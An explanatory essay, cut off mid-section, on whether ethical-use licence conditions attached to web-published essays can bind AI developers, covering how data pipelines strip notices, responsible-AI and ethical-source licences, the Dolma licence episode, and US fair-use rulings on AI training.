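# Can ethical-use conditions attached to published text bind AI developers?

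## How published text reaches a model and what a condition on it must do

An ethical-use condition lets others use a text only if they meet a stated ethical requirement. Some software authors have attached such conditions to their code for years. Writers have taken up the idea because companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text that other people published on the web. Some of those people object to any training, while others would allow it on certain terms, for example that nobody uses the model for surveillance or that its developer discloses the values it trains the model towards. Whether such terms can bind a developer depends partly on law and partly on what happens to a web page before a model is trained on it.

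Four instruments are in use. A responsible-AI licence (RAIL) covers a model, code or data and contains behavioural-use clauses, which forbid named kinds of use such as surveillance or medical diagnosis. An ethical source licence is a software licence that forbids uses its authors consider harmful, such as human rights abuses. A robots directive is a machine-readable instruction to programs that fetch web pages, usually in a site's robots.txt file. An opt-out registry is a database of works or sites whose owners refuse AI training, which developers can check before they train. None of these quite fits an essay with a condition attached, because the licences were developed for software and models, and the directives and registries mostly record a yes or no.

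A hypothetical cooperative of 200 writers has published 12,000 essays on its website. Each is about 1,500 tokens long, for a total of about 18 million tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models process text. The cooperative prints this sentence at the foot of every essay: "You may use this essay to train an AI model provided that nobody supplies the model for mass surveillance and that you publish the values you train it towards."

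### From the page to the training set

First, a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, collects the essay. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use the free web archive published by Common Crawl, a non-profit. Common Crawl says its crawler obeys robots.txt, so a site can use that file to keep the crawler from fetching the essay. The crawler does not interpret the prose it collects, so the sentence under the essay cannot stop it.

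Common Crawl reports that its September 2026 crawl alone holds 2.17 billion pages. In a submission to a British consultation on copyright, it estimated that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. Common Crawl is an interested party, but its share of at least one corpus that outsiders can inspect falls within that range. *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on a set of openly documented language models, reports that Common Crawl makes up 76% of Dolma 3, the training mix of the open model Olmo 3.

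Common Crawl stores the server's whole response in files that nobody alters afterwards, so the cooperative's notice is still there at this stage. The site's robots.txt, however, is stored apart from the page. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists robots.txt files as a separate download. Because the stored files are not altered, if the cooperative adopted its condition this year, copies from earlier crawls do not carry it. Common Crawl concedes, in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*, that its removal work is neither instant nor complete.

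Common Crawl places a general duty on its users to respect the terms of use of the sites it crawls. OpenWebSearch.eu's *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)*, which governs a European index of the web, likewise binds users to each content owner's terms. A user who wanted to comply would have to go back to millions of sites and read their terms.

Dataset builders then select from the crawled text. Few developers publish how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI did so in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number. From that pool and smaller sources of code, mathematics and academic papers, the team drew a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. If every essay got through once, the cooperative's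 essays would make up about three tokens in a million. A program that scores text quality could raise that share by repeating highly rated pages, or reduce it to zero.

### Where the notice disappears

Most notices are lost when builders convert HTML, the code behind a web page, into plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a key early step, and part of its purpose is to discard boilerplate such as navigation bars and hidden elements. The programs that do it use rules of thumb. One of them, jusText, splits a page into blocks and scores each on features such as its length and how many links it contains. A short line among footer links scores badly on both, whatever its content. Which pages survive also depends a good deal on the choice of program. When Li and colleagues ran three extraction programs on the same crawl and then applied the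 same filters, only 39% of the surviving pages survived under more than one program.

Older pipelines filtered text line by line. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, a widely used corpus whose filters kept only lines ending in a terminal punctuation mark. The filters also dropped lines containing phrases such as "terms of use" or "privacy policy", according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). A copyright line with no full stop fails the punctuation rule. The cooperative's sentence would pass both rules, largely by chance.

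Newer cleaners explicitly target legal text. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) lists "Terms", "Copyright" and "License" among its samples of boilerplate. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to clean web pages by imitating larger models. They instructed one of the larger models to keep author bylines and delete "standard copyright footers", and a worked example removes the line "Copyright belongs to the author" from the body of an article. A model trained on the cleaned text could learn who wrote an essay but not the terms attached to it.

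These are research pipelines. The evidence on commercial practice is thinner but points the same way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites a court filing in which Meta described removing copyright information, along with other repetitive text, as standard industry procedure to improve performance. A developer can therefore remove a notice without intending to conceal anything.

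Deduplication can also remove a notice. The *Olmo 3* pipeline marks repeated passages of 500 bytes or more for removal, but keeps at least one copy. The cooperative's sentence, at about 160 bytes, is too short to be marked on its own, but a full licence text repeated under 12,000 essays would be marked. *SwaFlow* used the same corpus without those removals, so developers using the same dataset can handle a notice differently. Where near-identical documents appeared on several sites, *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled one. If someone reposted an essay without its notice and the crawler reached that copy last, the version without the notice would be kept.

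A notice that survives all this becomes some thirty more tokens for the model to predict, and no program in the pipeline acts on it. Builders can act on notices when they choose to. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, the builders searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for three standard Creative Commons designations and then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand. Only 537 passed, because the builders could not confirm that the licence covered all the text on the others. Because the search depends on standard wording, it would not have found the cooperative's home-made sentence, and the builders would have left the essays out. Leaving them out respects the condition, but it also means that nobody trains on the essays under its terms.

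Images show the same pattern. CommonPool is a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs whose builders recorded each image's address and ignored the page around it. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 122 million of these samples still carry some copyright notice in the caption, the image or its metadata. A notice inside a work is more likely to stay with it than one on the surrounding page, but these notices did not keep the works out of CommonPool.

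### What training does with the text

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from the whole corpus by predicting the next token. A model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. For each batch of text the training program measures how badly the model predicted, a quantity called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form the rule is:

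new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. In the larger *Olmo 3* model, a batch held about 8 million tokens and the learning rate peaked at 0.0006. All the cooperative's essays together would fill a little over two batches out of nearly 700,000. In practice they would be scattered across thousands of batches, and each would contribute a little to adjustments that also reflect other writers' text. Models do memorise some passages, however. Where a model can reproduce a training text almost word for word without a user supplying it, the U.S. Copyright Office reasons that the text must exist in some form in the weights.

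Post-training follows pretraining and shapes a model's behaviour with much less data. Developers train the model on example answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers, and they use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well. For *Olmo 3*, post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 for pretraining. Developers do much of their deliberate work on model values during post-training. These values are the priorities and judgements a model shows consistently in what it says and does.

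The cooperative's essays go in during pretraining, but its demand about values mostly concerns post-training, and its ban on surveillance concerns what somebody does with the finished model, possibly years later or at another company. For instance, after Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. So the developer that copied the essays may never deal with the customer who breaks the condition.

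### Licence, contract and preference

In the United States, copyright gives an author the exclusive rights to reproduce a work, distribute copies, perform it publicly, display it publicly and prepare derivative works such as translations. These rights begin automatically when the author fixes the work in tangible form, so they don't depend on a printed notice, and removing the notice doesn't affect them. Lee and colleagues point out that a notice does make it harder for an infringer to plead ignorance.

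None of the listed rights covers learning from a text, or surveillance. Authors' control over training comes from their right over copying. Developers copy works repeatedly as they download them, convert them to other formats, put them into filtered subsets, move them to fast storage and reproduce them in batches during training. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that building the dataset and training on it both implicate the reproduction right. An exception may still excuse the copying. In the United States, this is fair use, a defence that allows some uses without permission. In the European Union, it is an exception for text and data mining, which is copying for automated analysis.

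A licence is permission from the rightholder to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright. The cooperative can issue one to the whole world without collecting a signature. Its force comes entirely from copyright, so a developer whose copying is lawful without the licence can ignore it. A contract rests on agreement. It can require things that copyright doesn't cover, such as publishing a list of values, but it binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that takes the essays from an archive may have agreed to nothing with the cooperative. A stated preference is a request backed by neither copyright nor agreement. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that the robots.txt convention began as a guideline, not a binding contract. Legislation can give such a preference legal force, as European Union law does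 for some refusals of data mining.

A requirement in a licence can be a condition or a covenant. If the developer breaks a condition, it loses the permission, and its copying can be infringement. If it breaks a covenant, it keeps the permission, and the cooperative must sue for breach of contract. A few words can decide which kind a requirement is. "You may train on this essay provided that you publish your values" reads as a condition, while "You may train on this essay, and you agree to publish your values" reads more like a covenant. The cooperative chose "provided that" because the Federal Circuit, a United States appeals court, treated that phrase as the usual mark of a condition in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a ruling on an open-source software licence.

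### The tests a condition must pass

A condition binds a developer only if it passes four tests. One is that the developer must need the permission or have agreed to the terms. If fair use covers the copying, the developer doesn't need the cooperative's permission. The missing notice also does little to help the cooperative, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that removing copyright information in the course of a fair use does not violate the federal ban on such removal.

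The condition must also reach the developer, and what counts as reaching it depends on the instrument. A developer that needs a licence and never saw the notice still has no licence, so ignorance does not help it much. Contract is harder for the cooperative to rely on, since a company can hardly agree to terms it had no chance to see. A machine-readable signal works only if the crawler can parse it. Even a developer willing to honour the condition cannot do so if its own software deletes the sentence before any employee sees it.

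Somebody must also be able to detect a breach, which means finding out both that the developer trained on the essays and that it failed to meet the terms. If the essays make up only three in every million training tokens, outsiders will find it hard to tell that they were used. The term on publishing values is much easier to check than the other term. Anyone can look for a developer's values on its website, but a contract to supply a police force or an intelligence agency may stay secret for years.

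Last, the condition needs a remedy that matters to the developer. Hutiri and colleagues argue that opting out is ineffective once a model has absorbed the work, and that later models trained on its output are beyond the original author's reach altogether. The dependable way to remove the essays is to retrain the model without them. For the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, that would mean repeating about 56 days of work, which *Olmo 3* prices at $2.75 million in computing time, and the largest commercial models cost far more. A credible threat of forced retraining would get a developer's attention. If it faced only small damages, the developer could treat them as a fee and keep the surveillance contract, and the cooperative did not offer its essays on those terms.

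## Writing the condition as a licence

Software developers wrote similar conditions before the cooperative wrote its sentence, and the cooperative could avoid their mistakes. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, the programmer who popularised the JSON data format, added one line to a standard permissive licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The *JSON License* (2002) defines neither "Good" nor "Evil".

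The line mostly troubled people who had no intention of using the software for evil. The open-source lawyer Meeker (2019) recounts in *Good and not Evil* that clients asked her for years what to do about it. IBM asked for separate terms, and by his own account Crockford gave the company, its customers, partners and "minions" permission to use one of his programs for evil. When a volunteer from Debian, a free operating system, wrote to him in 2010, Crockford answered that anyone who could not tolerate the licence should not use the software. Another contributor, in *Re: The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil* (2010), called the terms "trivially non-free" and complained that people could not tell whether a given use broke them. Fedora, a similar project, bars software under the licence, as Izdebski (2019) told its legal mailing list.

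The Hippocratic License replaces good and evil with a list. The Organization for Ethical Source wrote it with a legal non-profit, Corporate Accountability Lab, and drew the standards from agreements such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021), a licensee must not, for example, hold anyone in forced labour or arbitrarily interfere with a person's privacy. The text expressly makes these standards conditions of the permission. If a court strikes one of them down, the whole permission lapses, so no licensee can keep the work and shed the standard. (The organisation's FAQ describes a different outcome, in which the court removes the bad clause and the rest survives.)

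A writer could use this licence today, because it defines "Software" as any copyrighted work. An optional module bars government agencies and multinational corporations that take part in mass surveillance programmes, along with their agents and affiliates. But the module applies only to those kinds of licensee, so a start-up that trained a model on the essays and sold it to a surveillance contractor could argue that it isn't covered. The Organization for Ethical Source believes the licence is enforceable but concedes that nobody can be certain until a court tests it.

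### Inside a responsible-AI licence

Responsible-AI licences apply the same idea to models. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote one for its multilingual language model BLOOM. The licence begins by granting everyone a free, worldwide, "irrevocable" copyright licence to reproduce, adapt and distribute the model, subject to the terms that follow.

An attachment lists thirteen forbidden uses. Nobody may use BLOOM to harass others, to give medical advice, or to generate information for predicting whether a person will commit a crime. One item forbids spreading unlabelled machine-generated text in any context. When yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this item covered all of linguistic steganography, the study of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The version used by BigCode,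 a related project that builds models for programming, applies only when someone places the material in a public context.

The third part is the flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. If a company adapts BLOOM and rents the result to a hospital, it must write the thirteen restrictions into the hospital's contract as "an enforceable provision". In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) examined the same wording in a later version of the licence. He could not tell who may enforce the provision (BigScience, the company or a patient harmed by the misuse, for example), or whether the company must act if the hospital breaks the rules. He thinks a stronger licence would require each developer to enforce its terms, let earlier contributors and victims enforce them too, and require developers to pass on reports of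 suspected violations.

The BigScience licence is weakest on termination. Its only express termination clause withdraws patent rights from someone who brings a patent suit. BigScience also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but that is little help against a company running its own copy of the weights. If a user put the model to a prohibited use, BigScience would argue that the words "subject to the terms" make the list of prohibited uses a condition, and the user would argue that "irrevocable" makes it a covenant. BigCode's licence is better drafted because it drops "irrevocable" and makes compliance with the list "a condition to the grants".

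In August 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which has the same structure as BLOOM's licence and all but two of its thirteen restrictions, those on unlabelled machine text and impersonation. "Open" means that anyone may reuse and adapt the work, including commercially, as long as they pass on the restrictions, and "M" stands for model. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes the change from BLOOM's licence to a general one as involving no critical modifications.

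### How many developers use them

The fullest counts come from two studies of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, examined the 174,163 model repositories there that had a licence in January 2024. RAILs covered 41,700 of them (24.0%), up from 209 (about 1%) in September 2022. They were second only to the permissive Apache licence by number of repositories, but fourth by number of downloads. Image generators were the most common kind of model under RAILs, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion. Many developers of these models probably inherited the ethical terms through the flow-down clause rather than choosing them.

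The team also sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types and interviewed four researchers and developers who had released projects under such terms. The interviewees wanted to share their work but worried about how it would be used, and they lacked the legal expertise to write their own terms. One interviewee thought outsiders would struggle to tell modified licences apart. McDuff and colleagues concluded that the field needs standard clauses and tools for choosing among them.

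They then built such a tool. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, report that people used it to generate 308 licences in 14 months. Each licence contained ten mandatory clauses and could include any of fifteen optional ones. The tool would not have suited the cooperative, because it offers licences for models, source code and applications but not for text. The optional clause closest to the cooperative's ban covers only military surveillance, and 16% of the generated licences included it.

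In a newer count from the same paper, almost 650,000 of about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a licence; 12.1% carried behavioural-use clauses and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The percentages only make sense as shares of the licensed models, so roughly 79,000 models had behavioural-use clauses. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing. The number of models with these clauses nearly doubled in a little over a year, but their share fell by half. Some developers have also switched between licence types. DeepSeek put behavioural-use clauses on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source licence and back again.

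None of these figures measures whether anybody obeys the terms. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find code under a given licence inside another program, but they are much worse at showing how people use that program. Fingerprints hidden in a model, or watermarks in its output, might one day help trace a model to its source, but somebody would still have to notice the misuse and have somewhere to report it. For now, McDuff and colleagues suggest public complaint boards, modelled on those that open-source communities use.

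### The copyright problem under model licences

Model makers have not tested their terms in court either. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no model maker that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, even where evidence of misuse was clear. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices.

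Henderson and Lemley suspect that the makers have good reason to stay out of court. A licence depends on a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights have one. United States copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights arguably fall into that category, since they are a set of numbers that turns an input into an output.

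One objection is that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, infringes copyright even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such human-written original. A model's maker might instead claim copyright in the training data, but companies mostly scrape that from other people. The software that runs the model probably does qualify for copyright, but a user can switch to different software. Henderson and Lemley present this as an argument about how courts should rule. If they are right, a RAIL on weights can work only as a contract.

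### Turning the licence round

Text passes from an author to a developer, and the finished model passes from the developer to its users. A RAIL covers only the second step. BLOOM's licence contains the sentence "The Data is not licensed under this License", and the Stable Diffusion and BigCode licences contain nearly the same words. The cooperative needs a licence for the first step, where its copyright is much stronger than a developer's copyright in a model. Human beings wrote the essays, the essays are expressive rather than functional, and the cooperative's members own them, so Henderson and Lemley's main objection to model licences doesn't apply.

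They also note that only limits tied directly to the copyright grant count as conditions that a copyright suit can enforce. They cite *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a link between the broken term and the licensor's exclusive rights. Writing "provided that" may therefore not be enough to create a condition. If the licence requires a developer to publish its values before copying an essay, a developer that copies first looks like an infringer, if it needs a licence at all. If the licence also bans sales to surveillance agencies, a developer that sells a finished model to one three years later makes no new copy of the essay when it does so, and a court could easily treat that ban as a covenant rather than a condition.

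Henderson and Lemley also think a model will rarely be substantially similar to any one text in its training data, which United States law requires for the model to be a derivative work of that text. A company that receives only the weights may therefore never copy the essays in any sense that copyright recognises. The cooperative's copyright can reach the developer that copied the text, but the cooperative has to rely on that developer to bind its customers by contract.

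### The Dolma experiment

The most prominent attempt to put use restrictions on training text came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and lasted eight months. In August 2023 Ai2 released Dolma, the corpus behind its first OLMo models. According to the data sheet by Strubell, Subramani and colleagues (2023), Dolma held 3 trillion tokens and was covered by the medium-risk version of Ai2's own ImpACT licence. Researchers had to give contact details and agree to the intended use to get access, as The Decoder reported in *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*.

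Ai2's three ImpACT licences, for low, medium and high risk, share a set of forbidden uses. Users of medium-risk data may build on it and distribute the results, but not the data itself, and must pass on the use restrictions. *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) forbids use for military surveillance, for real-time biometric identification by police in public places and for predicting crimes. These bans are similar to the cooperative's. A user who breaks one has 30 days to correct the violation, after which Ai2 may end the licence, demand deletion of the data and publicly name the violator.

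The licence also contains a milder version of the cooperative's disclosure term. Before releasing anything built on the data, the user must tell Ai2 what it is for, and Ai2 may publish this report. To encourage honest reporting, the licence ends immediately for anyone who sues another user over the contents of a report.

The duty to pass the restrictions on may not apply to trained models, where the cooperative would need it. Ai2's plain-language summary counts a model trained on the data as a "data derivative", which would have to carry the restrictions onward, but it refers readers to the legal text for the actual terms. The low-risk legal text covers modifications of the data and derivative works "considered copyrighted works under U.S. copyright laws". If Henderson and Lemley are right about weights, a trained model is not a copyrighted work, so the duty does not apply to it.

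Ai2 was also licensing mostly other people's writing. In *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, the Hugging Face user hac541309 asked how a new licence could cover Wikipedia articles, which already had share-alike terms, and old books in which nobody holds copyright. A compiler can own a creative selection of material, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically filtering web pages is creative enough. The cooperative does not have this problem.

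Ai2 did not apply the restrictions to its own model, and as the licensor it did not have to. When OLMo was released at the start of February 2024, Willison (2024), in *Open Language Models (OLMos) and the LLM landscape*, noted that the model and code were under the Apache licence while the data was still under ImpACT. Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, which requires only attribution, on 15 April 2024. That was after OLMo's release, although McDuff and colleagues write that the change in Dolma's licence made the Apache release possible.

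Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains why it changed Dolma's licence. Researchers had used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as guessing what closed models had trained on and building multilingual models, and their feedback persuaded Ai2 that this work needed a more flexible licence. People who had already downloaded the data under ImpACT could use it under the new terms too. Ai2 reported no violations or failed attempts at enforcement. It dropped the restrictions because they hindered users it wanted, a problem that any group hoping for willing developers should expect.

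### Copyleft that reaches the model

Copyleft is a more ambitious way to pass terms on to later works. A copyleft licence lets people adapt a work on condition that they release the adaptation under the same licence. Free-software authors have long used such licences to keep improved versions of their programs free. Applied to text, a copyleft licence would oblige a developer that trained a model on an essay to release the model under the essay's terms, including any ethical conditions.

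The Hippocratic License has an optional copyleft module that comes close to this. It requires any "derivative work" to carry exactly the same conditions, and the licence can be used for an essay because it covers any copyrighted work. But the module applies to a model only if the model is a derivative work, which it rarely will be. A drafter could instead write that nobody may copy the essay for training unless they release the resulting model under the same licence. Releasing the model would then be a condition of copying the essay, whether or not the model resembles it.

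The alternative wording would be hard to comply with because a training corpus holds text from millions of sources. If the cooperative required the whole model to carry its exact terms, and another group required slightly different ones, no developer could satisfy both. A developer would drop one group's texts, or more likely both. Copyleft works in software partly because a few standard licences cover most of the code. Writers would need a similar standard, and even then most developers that sell access to a closed model would refuse to release it for the sake of text that makes up three in every million training tokens.

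### Objections and replies

Open-source advocates object to the whole approach. The Open Source Definition bars licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of endeavour. The freedom to run a program for any purpose is the first of the free-software movement's "four freedoms", and every exception leaves users unsure whether they may use the program. The Organization for Ethical Source says that its licence breaks the definition deliberately. It rejects the idea that technology is neutral, and it wants authors to weigh the rights of people affected by software as well as the freedom of its users.

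This dispute would affect the cooperative even though it publishes essays rather than software, because developers who want to call their models open source avoid data with restrictions on its use. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum, in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, judged that OLMo would "likely" meet the initiative's definition of open-source AI, and pointed to Dolma's new licence. Restrictions can also spread to people who never wanted them. The Freedom of Development Project added a list of prohibited uses to a variant of its model licence solely for compatibility with Stable Diffusion's terms. Because of that list, the variant, *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, carries a notice that it is not a free software licence and advises anyone who doesn't need that compatibility against using it.

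In *Behavioural use licensing won’t fix the negative impacts of AI*, Dodds supports licensing as one tool among several but thinks it can do little alone. He argues that bad actors ignore licences and that nobody can effectively monitor how others use a model or dataset. By the time a licensor finds a breach, most of the harm may be done, and withdrawing permission does not repair it. The licensor can amend the licence when people discover a new kind of harm, but existing users keep their old terms. Dodds also asks who would decide what counts as "untrustworthy information", a phrase in one proposed clause. He calls licences a "sticking plaster" and would rather start with regulators and supervised trials, as with medicines and pesticides.

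In the conference version of *Position* (2024), McDuff and colleagues reply that terms deter even without aggressive enforcement, because corporations employ lawyers to make sure they comply with the licences they adopt. Mitchell makes a similar but more cautious point, that a credible threat works on those who read the terms and can be found and held to account. Crockford's joke supports them, since IBM and Meeker's clients sought advice about a line that no court could easily apply.

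The reply is stronger for text than for models. Anyone with a computer can misuse a downloaded model, but only an organisation with money and a legal department can train a large one, so the cooperative's licensees are the kind of organisations that licence terms deter. But deterrence may not produce the result the cooperative wants, because a cautious lawyer who sees an unclear condition on 12,000 essays among billions of documents will probably tell the engineers to exclude the essays. Dodds's complaint about monitoring also stands, particularly for the surveillance ban. Vagueness is easier to reduce, by defining terms, although every definition leaves something out. A ban on military surveillance, for instance, does not cover police who scan faces in a shopping street.

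### Redrafting the cooperative's clause

By these standards, the sentence under the essays is poorly drafted. It doesn't define "mass surveillance" or set a date by which the developer must publish its values. The word "nobody" makes a developer's permission depend on what third parties do, which no legal department would accept. A better version might read as follows.

> 1. You may copy this essay to train an AI model only if you meet clauses 2 to 4, which are conditions of this permission.
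> 2. Before you copy the essay, you publish a document, free for anyone to read, stating the priorities and judgements you train your models to show. You keep the document up to date while you offer the model.
> 3. You do not supply the model, or any model you build from it, for mass surveillance. Mass surveillance means monitoring people's messages, movements or faces without individual suspicion of a crime.
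> 4. Your contract with anyone you supply forbids the same use, requires them to pass the ban on, and allows the cooperative to enforce it.
> 5. If you break a condition and do not put it right within 30 days of our notice, this permission ends. You then delete your copies of the essay and train no further model on it.

The new text gives permission to copy, because the authors control copying. The developer must publish its values before it copies anything, so a developer that skips this step never has permission. Clauses 3 and 4 replace "nobody" with things the developer itself can do, and clause 4 settles Mitchell's question about who may enforce a flow-down clause. BLOOM's licence has nothing like clause 5. The 30-day period, taken from the Hippocratic and ImpACT licences, gives a developer that made an honest mistake a reason to answer the letter.

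The 200 writers each own the rights to their essays unless they have signed them over, so they must authorise the cooperative to license the essays and enforce the licence on their behalf. Deduplication of training data could remove a licence this long from most of the essays, so the cooperative should publish it once, on its own page with a version number, and put a short sentence under each essay that names the licence and links to it.

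Better drafting does not fix the weakness in clause 3. The clause governs what the developer does after copying the text, so a judge who follows *MDY v. Blizzard* may treat it as a covenant, regardless of the label in clause 1. The cooperative could then enforce its surveillance ban only against a developer that had agreed to it.

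## When United States copyright law makes a developer need the licence

The cooperative's licence, however well drafted, has force under copyright law only where copying the essays without it would infringe. In the United States, that depends mostly on fair use. A developer whose copying is fair use could publish nothing about its values and sell the model to a surveillance agency, and the cooperative would have to look for a claim in contract.

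Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors in the Copyright Act. They look at the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's value or potential market. No factor requires them to judge whether the use is ethical. Under the first factor, they mainly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new and does more than replace the original.

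Three cases on AI training matter most. *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* concern language models trained on books. Judges William Alsup and Vince Chhabria of the federal trial court for Northern California, respectively, ruled on them two days apart in June 2025. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerns a legal search engine. On 29 September 2026 it became the first AI-training case decided by a United States appeals court. The table shows which side each factor favoured.

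| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (on appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross, slightly |
| Amount taken | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Fair use? | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the training was for

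Alsup called Anthropic's use of the books "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared the model to a person who reads widely and then writes, and thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on a book they had read. Chhabria agreed that the purpose was transformative, because people read books for entertainment or instruction but use a language model to edit emails, translate passages or write skits.

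Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had the narrower aim of competing with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in judicial opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor and its subcontractor used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. Ross's finished product showed customers no headnotes, only passages from opinions, which nobody owns.

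Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose much like Thomson Reuters's own and hoped to compete with it directly. The consultant Brinsa (2026) goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The judges accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers, but they focused on the purpose of the final product. Westlaw and Ross both helped researchers find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross also didn't need the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

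Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work. The cooperative could say the same of each essay, however small its share of the training data. But the two California judges accepted that training a language model reasonably requires copying whole books.

The ruling would help the cooperative most against a developer that trained a model on the essays to produce similar essays. It would help less against a general chatbot, and the court noted that Ross's system was not generative. Lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have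 Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's fair use analysis should worry those defendants. Authors Alliance, a group of authors that favours broad fair use, disagrees with the court in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

Under this factor, fair use may protect a model that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence agency better than a model that writes essays. The first has a very different purpose from an essay and takes no readers from it, while the second is a closer substitute. The cooperative's members may find this perverse, because intelligence work is the use the cooperative most wants to prevent, and many of them would tolerate a model that writes essays.

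### Pirated copies

Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million from pirate libraries. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent, general-purpose library was not, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them. The company settled that part of the case. Chhabria, by contrast, considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries in light of the training they served and found them fair. He left open a claim that Meta had shared books with other users while downloading them.

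Ross's conduct raised a milder version of the problem. Brinsa reports a footnote about attempts to get into Westlaw with other people's credentials or under false pretences. The court said these attempts counted against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

None of this helps the cooperative much, because anyone can read its essays free on its website. It could argue that a copy made in breach of its licence is as unauthorised as a pirated one, but Alsup objected to Anthropic taking for free what it could have bought, and the cooperative doesn't charge for its essays. His separation of storage from training is more promising, because a developer that keeps crawled essays for years without having decided how to use them may have to justify the storage separately. But Alsup let Anthropic keep its scans of purchased books in the same library, so this argument is weak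 when the copies aren't pirated.

### Market harm

Authors have argued that training harms their market in three ways: the model reproduces their works, developers avoid paying licence fees, and the model's output competes with what they write.

The reproduction argument failed in both California cases. The *Bartz* authors did not allege that Anthropic's model gave users infringing copies, and in *Kadrey* the evidence was that Meta's model would produce no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. Both judges also rejected the argument that the authors had lost licence fees. Chhabria explained that this argument is circular, because a fee counts as lost only if the developer owed it, and fair use decides whether the developer owed it.

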